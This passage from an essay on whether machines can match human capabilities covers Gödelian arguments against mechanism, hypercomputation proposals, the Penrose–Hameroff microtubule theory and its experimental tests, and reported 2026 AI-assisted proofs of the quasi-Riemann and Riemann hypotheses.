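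Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to searching networks for a path. In a version with a time limit of T steps, a person can give a short proof that a certain program will not halt in time, but A has to run for almost T steps before it can give that answer. They also show that a similar limit applies to systems that give roughly accurate probabilities instead of certain answers.

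They state that they are not trying to show, as Lucas and Penrose were, that people can outdo every AI system. The person's proof assumes that A is accurate, so the theorem does not cover a system that sometimes makes mistakes. The trick also works on people. Suppose the program asks Maria whether it will finish, and loops for ever if she says "yes". If Maria never says anything false, she cannot say "yes", so the program stops. A friend who trusts her can predict this, and so can a second computer that takes her accuracy as an axiom. The result therefore shows that for each accurate reasoner there is a true answer it cannot give, but it does not show that people have a capability that machines in general must lack.

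### Can arithmetic verify its own consistency?

In *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026), Artemov argues that logicians have drawn too strong a conclusion from Gödel's second theorem. He accepts that PA cannot prove Con(PA) but denies that Con(PA) is a faithful statement of PA's consistency.

A real proof is a finite sequence of formulas, and its code is an ordinary number. PA's axioms also hold in "non-standard" structures that contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. When PA proves something about every x, the result must also hold for these elements. In some of these structures, an extra element counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although no real proof corresponds to it. Artemov says such elements make Con(PA) a stronger claim than consistency as Hilbert understood it, which concerned only real proofs.

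His alternative deals with proofs one at a time. PA cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but for any fixed level of complexity it can define truth for sentences up to that level. Given a proof, a procedure s finds the level it needs and shows that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. So every line is true, and the proof cannot end in 0 = 1. Artemov shows that PA can verify that the procedure always works:

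PA proves: for every x, s(x) is a proof in PA that x is not a proof of 0 = 1

Con(PA) is the same statement without the words "s(x) is a proof in PA that". PA cannot remove these words, because it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. PA can prove neither Con(PA) nor G(PA).

Whether this proves consistency depends on more than the formula. Artemov describes a trivial procedure that also satisfies it. It first checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If x is not, PA can confirm this by calculation. If x is, PA is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that x is not a proof of 0 = 1. PA can also verify that this procedure always works, though the procedure gives no reason to think that PA is consistent. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a sound informal proof behind the formal one. He adds that the traditional view also needs an informal judgement, since logicians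 must decide which formula expresses consistency.

Artemov says that his result undercuts Lucas and Penrose. It weakens Lucas's claim that minds can affirm their own consistency while machines cannot. But the formal part of Lucas's argument concerns the Gödel sentence G(F), which the machine still cannot prove. An older objection is that we do not know whether a system matching our minds is consistent. This objection is more damaging to Lucas and doesn't depend on Artemov's view of what consistency means.

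### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. Let K be everything an idealised human mathematician could ever prove, and assume that all of it is true.

1. Suppose that some machine proves exactly the sentences in K.
2. Since these sentences are all true, the machine is consistent, so there is a true sentence of arithmetic that it cannot prove.
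3. That sentence is not in K. Its denial is not in K either, because it is false.
4. So no human proof could ever settle the question.

It follows that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, at least in mathematics, or some problems of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable for us, or both. Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

Lucas claims outright that the mind surpasses every machine. Gödel believed this too, but did not think he had a proof. He hoped that a better understanding of the paradoxes about truth and similar concepts would one day provide one. A mechanist can accept the disjunction and conclude that some problems are beyond us. Refuting that conclusion would require showing that people could in principle solve every problem in arithmetic, and there is little evidence that they could.

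Koellner makes the disjunction precise with a system called EAT, which adds axioms about truth and K to ordinary arithmetic. Under these axioms, everything in K is true, and K contains every truth of elementary logic and whatever follows from its members by simple inference. If the mathematician can prove something, they can also prove that it is provable. The logician William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction from these axioms. He and Timothy Carlson also determined which versions of mechanism the axioms allow.

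| Version of mechanism | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the idealised mathematician can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mathematician can prove that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| The mathematician can prove of one particular machine that it does this | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. You can know that one of a million lottery tickets will win without knowing which one. Similarly, the axioms allow the mathematician to know that some machine is an exact match, but not which. Koellner thinks that Lucas and the early Penrose may have mistaken ruling out the claim in the last row for ruling out mechanism altogether. His analysis shows that nobody can prove from EAT's assumptions alone that the mind is not a machine, though it doesn't show that the mind is one.

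These assumptions are very generous to Lucas and Penrose. The idealised mathematician knows logical truths that contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants this for the sake of argument but doubts that the idealisation makes sense, and a reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America calls it his main difficulty with Penrose's arguments. The idealisation matters for the two-branch argument because no actual person has such abilities, and a lookup table could contain every proof that human mathematicians will ever write. Even if the idealised mind did surpass every machine, that would not show that real mathematicians have done or will do anything a machine could not.

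Gödel thought that if the mind surpassed every machine, its workings could not be reduced to those of the brain, which seemed to him to be a finite machine made of neurons. Penrose avoids this conclusion by looking for non-computable physics in the brain. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might become unpredictable even to someone who knew all its parts, and might answer Gödel's questions correctly. He wrote that its builders would then have created a mind, and that it would no longer be right to call it a machine. The two-branch argument requires only that people could build such a system, whatever they called it.

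## The non-computable branch: what other process could there be, and could it be built?

If some human capability, such as mathematical insight, is not computable, then something in people must reliably produce right answers that no Turing machine could calculate. Ordinary randomness can't do this, since fair coin tosses make no new function computable. Mathematicians have described many devices that could do it, called hypercomputers, but nobody has built one.

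### Turing's oracle

Turing (1938), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, imagined a machine that could consult "a kind of oracle". It works like any other Turing machine until it enters a special state, where it submits a yes-or-no question to the oracle. The answer determines which of two states it enters next. If the oracle answers questions about halting correctly, the machine can solve the halting problem.

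The only thing Turing wrote about the oracle's nature was that it "cannot be a machine". By a machine he meant something that carries out a purely mechanical process, so the remark seems to leave room for a physical oracle of another kind. But his purpose was mathematical. He showed that no machine with a given oracle can determine, for every machine with that oracle, whether it will go on printing digits forever. A stronger oracle could settle this, but the machines that used it could not answer the same question about themselves, and the same is true for each stronger oracle after that.

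If the argument from Gödel's theorem shows that the mind is not a Turing machine, it also shows that the mind is not a Turing machine with an oracle for halting. Someone who could see that such a machine's reasoning was sound, oracle included, could write down a Gödel sentence for it, just as Lucas does for an ordinary machine. Finding one non-computable process in the brain would therefore not explain the unlimited insight that Lucas and Penrose credit to mathematicians.

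Ord explains in *Hypercomputation* that an oracle needs surprisingly little information. Suppose exactly 412 of 1,000 programs halt. Someone who knows this number can run all the programs side by side, wait until 412 have stopped, and conclude that the other 588 never will. The number takes only ten binary digits to write. In the same way, 70 digits could settle which of about 10<sup>21</sup> programs halt, although no algorithm can calculate a limit on how long the wait might be. But an engineer could also write those 70 digits into the table of an ordinary Turing machine, so a true hypercomputer needs an endless supply of such digits.

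### Weights with infinitely many digits

A single real number can hold an endless supply of digits, and Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, describes a neural network that uses them. At each step, neuron i takes the value

x<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = σ(Σ a<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>(t) + Σ b<sub>ij</sub>u<sub>j</sub>(t) + c<sub>i</sub>)

Here the x<sub>j</sub> are the current values of the neurons, the u<sub>j</sub> are the inputs, and a<sub>ij</sub>, b<sub>ij</sub> and c<sub>i</sub> are fixed weights. The function σ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. If all the weights are fractions, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can, and Siegelmann counted 886 neurons in one that can run any algorithm.

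If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can compute more. For example, the nth binary digit of one weight could be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and the network could read off the digits one by one. Siegelmann and colleagues showed that, in polynomial time, such networks can compute exactly what an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can compute when it also receives hints. The hints don't have to be computable, but all inputs of the same length must share one hint, and its length can grow only polynomially with theirs.

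The logician Martin Davis pointed out in *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002) that the weights are in effect inputs, even though Siegelmann doesn't call them that. He thought getting arbitrary outputs from arbitrary inputs was "not an astounding feat". The mathematician José Félix Costa had defended the model by arguing that its official inputs are finite and ordinary, and that the interesting result is its exact match with the algorithm that receives hints. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't explain how the answers got into the weight.

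The main difficulty for a brain is where a useful uncomputable weight would come from. If growth and learning are computable and start from computable conditions, they produce computable weights. If chance sets some of the digits, the weight will almost certainly be uncomputable, but its digits won't encode the answers to any problem. A useful weight would need a source that already contained the answers, and that source would be the real hypercomputer.

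Siegelmann argues that infinite precision is a reasonable idealisation, because the planets move according to the exact values of their masses and of the constant of gravity, whether or not anyone can measure them. But her networks have to use the distant digits, which noise makes very hard. In a simplified version, the network brings the next digit to the front by doubling the number, which also doubles any error. An error of 1 per cent swamps the signal after six or seven doublings, and an error of 10<sup>−20</sup> does so after about 66.

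*Super-Turing Computation* describes another version, in which all the weights are fractions and the extra power comes from a coin with an uncomputable bias. Estimating each further binary digit of the bias takes about four times as many tosses, so 20 digits take roughly a trillion. Davis's question also applies to the coin, because something must have given it a bias that encodes useful answers.

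### Infinite work in finite time

Other designs don't store the answers in advance. Ord describes an accelerated Turing machine, which takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Since

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program halts, it writes 0 on a chosen square, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program ever stops. After two seconds, the square shows the right answer. But the machine's parts would have to move faster than light after a while, unless they also shrank without limit.

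General relativity might offer a way round this. In some solutions of its equations, a traveller could leave a computer behind and, in a finite time, reach a point where signals could arrive from any time in the computer's endless future. The computer could run a program with no time limit and send a signal only if the program stopped. Nobody knows whether our universe contains such a region, and the traveller would probably not survive the intense radiation there.

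The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum method for deciding whether an equation in whole numbers has a solution, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do for every equation. Kieu starts with a simple quantum system in its lowest energy state and slowly changes it into one whose lowest energy reveals the answer:

H(t/T) = (1 − t/T)H<sub>B</sub> + (t/T)H<sub>P</sub>

H<sub>B</sub> describes the energies of the simple system, H<sub>P</sub> describes those of the system that encodes the equation, and T is the total time. If the change is slow enough, the system very probably ends in its lowest state. Syropoulos (2008), in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, accepts the method in principle and thinks that Kieu has answered his critics. The difficulty is knowing how long T must be. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient T and a limit on the energies involved for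 every equation, an ordinary computer could simulate the process and find the answer, which Matiyasevich's proof rules out.

Syropoulos also thinks that people already compute the uncomputable. A machine that checked Fermat's last theorem case by case would never finish, yet Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. But Turing's machine for listing proofs would eventually reach a proof like Wiles's too, because it goes through proofs rather than cases. Wiles found his proof much faster than that machine would, but his speed isn't evidence of an uncomputable process.

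Ordinary quantum computers don't provide a non-computable process, since they are faster at some tasks but can't compute any function that a classical computer can't. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, explain why the continuous numbers in a quantum state don't act like Siegelmann's weights. A finite region can store only a limited amount of information, and a measurement recovers only part of the information that describes the state. They also find no reason to think that general intelligence depends on quantum effects.

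A commenter on *Can somebody explain this to me?*, a forum post about physics and hypercomputation, lists four assumptions that together rule out physical hypercomputers. The assumptions are that the laws of physics are computable, that they cover everything that happens, that the state of the world at one time determines its state at all others, and that finite-precision measurements are enough to work out the consequences. Any proposed hypercomputer has to break at least one. Accelerating computers in strange regions of spacetime break the third, and infinitely precise weights break the fourth. Nobody has proved all four, so *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) recommends staying agnostic about cleverer designs even after rejecting every existing one.

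### Could anyone recognise a hypercomputer?

Davis's second criticism, in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, is that no finite set of observations could show that a device is a hypercomputer. He imagines engineers who guarantee that their device will print an uncomputable sequence of numbers. However long the audience watches, they see only finitely many numbers, and an ordinary program can print any finite list.

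A box that supposedly solved the halting problem would be slightly easier to test. If it answered "halts", someone could run the program and eventually confirm the answer. But running the program could never confirm the answer "runs for ever". A faulty box that gave this answer for a program that halts after 10<sup>100</sup> years would pass every test anyone could carry out.

Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, likes this argument but worries that it proves too much. Nobody can check that a pocket calculator multiplies every pair of numbers correctly either, yet we are confident that it multiplies. The calculator differs from a hypercomputer in that anyone can check any single product with pencil and paper, and we understand its circuits. A hypercomputer might earn similar trust if a well-tested theory of physics implied that it would work. Davis's argument is therefore strong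 against claims based on output alone but weaker against claims based on a known mechanism.

The same applies to people, since an ordinary program could print every proof that a mathematician ever writes. To show that human insight belongs on the non-computable branch, someone would have to find a process in the brain that follows uncomputable laws. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Davis says that brains certainly execute algorithms, but that whether they do anything else "remains unknown". He thinks the simplest assumption is that they don't.

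### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

Penrose looked for such a process in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, which changes smoothly according to computable laws. When someone measures the system, only one of the states appears. Physicists call this collapse, and in the standard theory the result is random. Penrose proposed that gravity causes collapse even when nobody is measuring, and that the result is neither random nor computable.

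Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested where in the brain this might happen. Microtubules are protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. They consist of many copies of a protein called tubulin. Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction, combines five claims:

1. Large numbers of tubulin molecules enter a shared superposition.
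2. The superposition lasts long enough in warm, wet tissue for gravity to act on it.
3. Gravity then makes it collapse.
4. No algorithm could calculate the result of the collapse.
5. These collapses produce conscious experience and affect what neurons do.

The time before collapse is

t = ħ/E<sub>G</sub>

where E<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. More displaced mass means a faster collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, report that Hameroff and Penrose originally set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a rhythm of 40 cycles a second in the brain's electrical activity. This required about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins. Since 2014 they have also used a much shorter time, 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds, which requires about 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins, or one in ten thousand of those in the brain.

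### How long a superposition could last

The claim that superpositions last long enough has attracted the most criticism. Collisions with surrounding molecules quickly destroy a superposition's quantum character in a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that decoherence would take about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds in a microtubule. That is a million times too short even for the revised theory, and 250 billion times too short for the original.

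Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a superposition whose parts were much further apart than in theirs. Using their own assumptions, they calculated that the superposition would last between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. This would be long enough for the revised theory but still hundreds of times too short for the original. Both Tegmark's estimate and theirs are calculations, and nobody has measured how long a superposition of this kind lasts in a living brain.

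Experiments with light have found some quantum effects in microtubules outside the body. Tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin, absorbs ultraviolet light and passes the energy to its neighbours. Ma and Wang report that the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres, further than a simple classical model easily explains, and that one experiment found a quantum state lasting 10<sup>−8</sup> seconds. But these effects involve energy moving between parts of molecules, which is far less demanding than what the theory requires, a superposition of displaced mass shared by at least billions of tubulins.

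### Gravity and collapse

The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a rule for gravity-related collapse with the same collapse time as Penrose's, in which collapse also gives particles continual tiny jolts. Jolted electric charges should emit faint radiation. To test the rule, Sandro Donadi and colleagues placed a germanium detector under about 1,400 metres of rock in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory and recorded radiation for about two months. They published the results in 2020.

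The predicted radiation is proportional to 1/R<sub>0</sub><sup>3</sup>, where R<sub>0</sub> is the distance over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. The simplest version of the rule sets R<sub>0</sub> at about 0.05 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres for germanium. Donadi and colleagues saw so little radiation that R<sub>0</sub> must be at least 0.54 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres. The experiment therefore rules out the simplest version, which predicts over a thousand times too much radiation.

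In 2022 members of the team concluded that a theory of consciousness built on this version was highly implausible. The result doesn't rule out Penrose's own proposal, which leaves open how a collapse unfolds and need not involve radiation. The experiment counts against one account of gravity-related collapse, but doesn't show whether the results of a collapse are computable.

### Anaesthetics and microtubules

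If consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disrupting those processes. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* adds that decades of research on other targets, such as the receptors on nerve cells, have not fully explained how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness.

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested the idea on eight male rats. They gave each rat the anaesthetic gas isoflurane in repeated sessions and timed how long it took to lose the reflex of turning itself upright. Partway through the series, they injected epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug. After the injection, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer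 to lose the reflex (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight rats took longer.

This result is weaker because the drug sessions always came last, so the rats may have grown used to the gas. Khan and colleagues put this effect at no more than about 40 seconds, which is less than the 69-second difference. But when they left out eight unusually long or short times, the confidence interval for the difference fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, and growing used to the gas could explain nearly all of that range. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of a longer series of sessions. A better test would give some rats the drug and others a dummy injection over the same schedule.

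Some further evidence suggests that microtubules matter. Ma and Wang report that a later study broadly repeated the finding in mice, using different drugs, and that cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs responded differently to inhaled anaesthetics. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment on microtubules in solution, in which the anaesthetic etomidate reduced the distance that light energy travelled from 6.6 to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane reduced it to 5.8. The experimenters suggested that the drugs had changed the electrical interactions between tryptophans, but the results don't show that this change causes unconsciousness.

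In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025), who also worked on the rat study, treats such findings as support for Penrose and Hameroff. But microtubules carry materials around neurons and help connections between neurons change, so a drug that affects them could alter anaesthesia without any quantum superposition. More direct tests have yet to be done. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes measuring quantum coherence in microtubules and checking whether ordinary doses of anaesthetic reduce the light that groups of tryptophans emit together.

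Even if all these experiments succeeded, they would show only that the brain uses quantum effects. An ordinary computer can simulate those effects, however slowly, so the brain's abilities would remain on the computable branch. The non-computable branch depends on the fourth claim in the list, that no algorithm could calculate the result of a collapse. No experiment has tested this claim. So far, measured results have matched the random pattern that standard quantum mechanics predicts. If physicists found a different pattern, an algorithm could still reproduce any finite record of it, so they would also need a well-supported theory with uncomputable laws. Penrose has not provided the equations of such a theory.

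### Could someone build it into a machine?

Suppose, though, that Penrose is right. Line 4 of the two-branch argument is the claim that the non-computable process is physical and that someone could build it into a machine. Chalmers relies on a similar claim in his reply to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus. He points out that artificial intelligence doesn't have to be a classical computer, or even a computer at all. If the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes, an artificial system could use them too. If expert skill relies on processes that don't follow explicit rules, as Dreyfus thought, a machine could use those, and neural networks may already do so.

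The reply works well against Penrose, who regards the brain as a physical mechanism. But "could use them" may mean only that no law of nature forbids using them, and engineers might still be unable to. So whether line 4 holds depends on what the process is like.

**A physical process that engineers can reproduce.** If collapses in microtubules do something uncomputable, engineers might make artificial microtubules, or another material with the same effect, and connect them to ordinary electronics. They wouldn't need to know which uncomputable function the device computed. Ord distinguishes processes we can use to calculate a specified mathematical function from those we can use only to imitate other physical processes. He imagines a mineral whose rods all have the same uncomputable length. Nobody can define that length mathematically, but you can measure one rod to predict how the others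 will behave. Engineers could similarly copy a brain process that they couldn't describe with an equation, even though, as Davis argues, nobody could prove it uncomputable. Machines could then have human abilities, but they would need new hardware.

The non-computable process might be **a physical process that engineers cannot reproduce in practice**. It might need billions of molecules in an arrangement that only a growing embryo can produce, or a history too long and complicated to repeat. Machines could still match any human capability in principle, because building one with this process would break no law of nature, but the delay could last indefinitely. Faster digital computers would not help, because they would still compute only the computable functions. A program could in principle match any bounded stretch of human behaviour, as the lookup table shows, but there might be no program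 much smaller than the table. Forecasts of human-level machines based on the growth of computing power would then be useless.

Such a process may not stay out of reach forever, since pregnancy already produces brains from ordinary chemicals. Engineers who couldn't make the crucial part from scratch might grow living neurons and connect them to a computer. Some people would refuse to call the result a machine, although Chalmers counts brains with technological implants as artificial for the purposes of his argument. He also expects biological parts to limit how fast such a system could become.

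A **non-physical process** is the only possibility that blocks the conclusion in principle. If a soul or other non-physical mind gives people an ability, and nothing engineers do to matter can produce or attract such a mind, no machine can have that ability. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a mind, but he calls this the most important remaining form of resistance and doesn't regard the matter as settled while we know so little about the brain and consciousness.

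To deny that machines could match a human ability, a dualist has to hold both that the ability comes from something non-physical and that no artificial system could ever acquire it. On the dualist's account, every healthy human brain somehow comes to have a non-physical mind, although parents only start a physical process. If a lawful connection between matter and mind explains this, an artificial brain with the right structure might acquire a mind in the same way. Turing made a similar point in 1950 in reply to the objection that God gives souls only to human beings. He wrote that people who built thinking machines would no more be usurping God's power to create souls than people who have children.

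## What a demonstrated capability settles

If a digital computer already does something, we can place that capability on the computable branch without a theory of the brain or the soul. A digital computer only runs algorithms, so the working program is itself an algorithm for the task. The demonstration also shows that someone has found the algorithm and that it runs in an acceptable time on existing hardware, neither of which the two-branch argument can establish. We need the general argument only for capabilities that no machine has yet shown.

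A demonstration covers only what the computer did. A pocket calculator shows that multiplication is computable, but it doesn't show that knowing when to multiply is computable. When a person and a computer work together, we have to ask how much the computer contributed.

### Earlier predictions

In 1950 Turing listed things people said no machine would ever do: learn from experience, use words properly, do something really new, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought most of these claims came from induction: people had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose, and concluded that machines had to be like that. Programs now learn from experience and use words properly, and in 2026 they proved hundreds of new theorems. No such demonstration could settle whether a machine can enjoy strawberries and cream, because enjoying something involves more than behaving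 in a certain way.

Optimists have been wrong too. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. A program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess, so he had overestimated how much intelligence the game requires.

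Mathematical insight remained a favourite example of a non-algorithmic ability long after computers had mastered chess. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes him, he later suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. The blog thezvi reports that such a proof appeared 35 days after he suggested that date. Tao was forecasting timing and did not claim that a machine could never prove it.

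### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number X, roughly one number in ln X is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), so near a million about one in 14 is. A more careful version of this rule estimates how many primes there are below X. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error in the estimate to the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

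where s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum works only if the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other value except s = 1. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2.

If no zero has a real part above some number θ, the estimate is wrong by at most about X<sup>θ</sup>, ignoring smaller factors. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes below 10<sup>24</sup>, and the Riemann hypothesis, with θ = 1/2, implies that the estimate of that count is off by at most about 10<sup>12</sup>. Until October 2026, nobody had proved such a limit for any θ below 1.

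On 6 October OpenAI released a proof for θ = 7/8, which allows an error of about 10<sup>21</sup> in the same example. Mathematicians call such a result the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) gives the exact theorem, which also covers a large family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who had done this would have won an instant Fields Medal, as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University thinks most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

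The full proof came six weeks later, on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

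Alpöge chose the approach. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler problem about polynomials. Stepanov wanted to limit the number N of points that satisfy certain equations. He constructed a polynomial of degree d that equals zero at every one of these points, and does so m times over, as (x − 2)<sup>3</sup> does three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

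N ≤ d/m

and a large m gives a tight limit. One detects repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge proposed a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested √X transformations, or a thousand of them when X is a million. Alpöge gives this as one of dozens of such contributions, and wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

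This account of who did what comes almost entirely from Alpöge. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that specialists cannot make sense of the outline in his note. Their confidence in the proof comes from the code.

Lean's kernel, which checks the code, is a small conventional program, not another AI model. It tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The day after the announcement, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. They ran several independently written checkers, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these come with formal proofs that they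 cannot accept an incorrect proof.

A proof checker could still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, or one that relies on a hidden assumption. The communities therefore confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

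### What exhaustive search could always do

Lean's rules are mechanical, like those of any formal system. Since the Riemann hypothesis has a proof from Lean's axioms, Turing's machine for listing proofs would eventually have reached one without any insight. The same is true of every theorem that anyone can prove from fixed axioms.

Alpöge's result therefore adds nothing to the case that such proofs are computable in principle. People had doubted that a computer could find one in a reasonable time. If the lines of the Lean code average 40 characters, with 100 possible symbols for each character, the number of possible texts as long as the code has about 1.4 billion digits. A much shorter proof may well exist, but trying every text of even 100 pages would also be infeasible. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, published a few weeks before the proof appeared, Klainerman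 (2026) made the same distinction between what is computable in principle and what can be found in a reasonable time, and added that AI makes the search more effective by suggesting promising routes.

A practical search depends on judging which few steps are worth trying. Turing called the ability to make such judgements without conscious reasoning "intuition", and distinguished it from the "ingenuity" needed to arrange the steps of an argument. Runge thinks programs that learn to prove theorems show that a computer can learn at least part of intuition. The Riemann proof is strong evidence for this, because even with a mathematician choosing the general direction, no program could have got through a search of that size without good judgement about where to look.

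### How much of the insight was human?

A sceptic can reply that Alpöge supplied the decisive idea, and that Claude only carried it out. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. Quanta Magazine also thinks that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, needed the expertise of the person guiding it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

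The reply is right that the proof doesn't show a computer finding the whole argument alone. But the proof leaves much less for non-computable insight to explain. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude made dozens of suggestions that amazed an expert in the field. Before November, most people would have called such suggestions insight if a mathematician had made them. The sceptic now has to say that choosing the approach was non-computable while everything Claude contributed was computable, and explain why they differ.

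Other results involved different amounts of human help. OpenAI attributes its quasi-Riemann proof to an internal model and lists no human authors. But kwnorton reports in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that the company acknowledged departing from its standard procedure for this work, so it would be rash to call the proof fully autonomous. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) proves a later and weaker version, with θ = 599/600. Its author supplied the idea and improved the first proof, which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude failed, but in the process it found a different new result, which two of the company's mathematicians then examined.

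A more specific form of the objection concerns new concepts. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) gives the example of a chessboard missing two diagonally opposite corners, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements one by one teaches you almost nothing. But if you colour the squares in the usual way, every domino covers one square of each colour, while the board has 30 of one and 32 of the other, so the covering is impossible. Asvin G. thought that AI systems could not yet create a concept like this colouring while working on a single problem.

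The quasi-Riemann proof doesn't refute this, because it introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, told Quanta Magazine that it was a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. It is not yet clear whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself introduced any new concepts. The Hindustan Times quotes two Oxford mathematicians on it. Jonathan Keating thinks it uses "completely different ingredients", and James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough. If it contains no new concepts, mathematicians overestimated what the problem required, much as Hofstadter did with chess. If it does contain some, they will want to know whether Alpöge or Claude introduced them.

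Sceptics also point to the training data. Klainerman observes that language models learn from finished mathematical writing, which leaves out the act of imagination behind it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) similarly regards OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids as derived from a theory that people had built. Someone who believes in non-computable insight could add that the mathematical literature stores human insight and computers merely draw on it.

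This position is coherent, but mathematicians draw on the same texts. A program uses computation to derive anything it gets from a finite collection of texts, and here it helped derive something that generations of experts had failed to find with the same texts available. A defender of this position would have to identify ideas that people can derive from the texts but programs cannot. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports one such prediction, that AI will fail to prove most theorems whose current proofs depend on building a body of abstract theory. Researchers could test this by withholding the relevant theory from a model's training data.

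### What the proof means for Penrose

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem assumes a machine that captures everything mathematicians can prove, and tries to derive a contradiction from that assumption. It doesn't imply that a computer will fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's axioms have their own Gödel sentence, and if the axioms are consistent, the new proof doesn't make that sentence provable from them.

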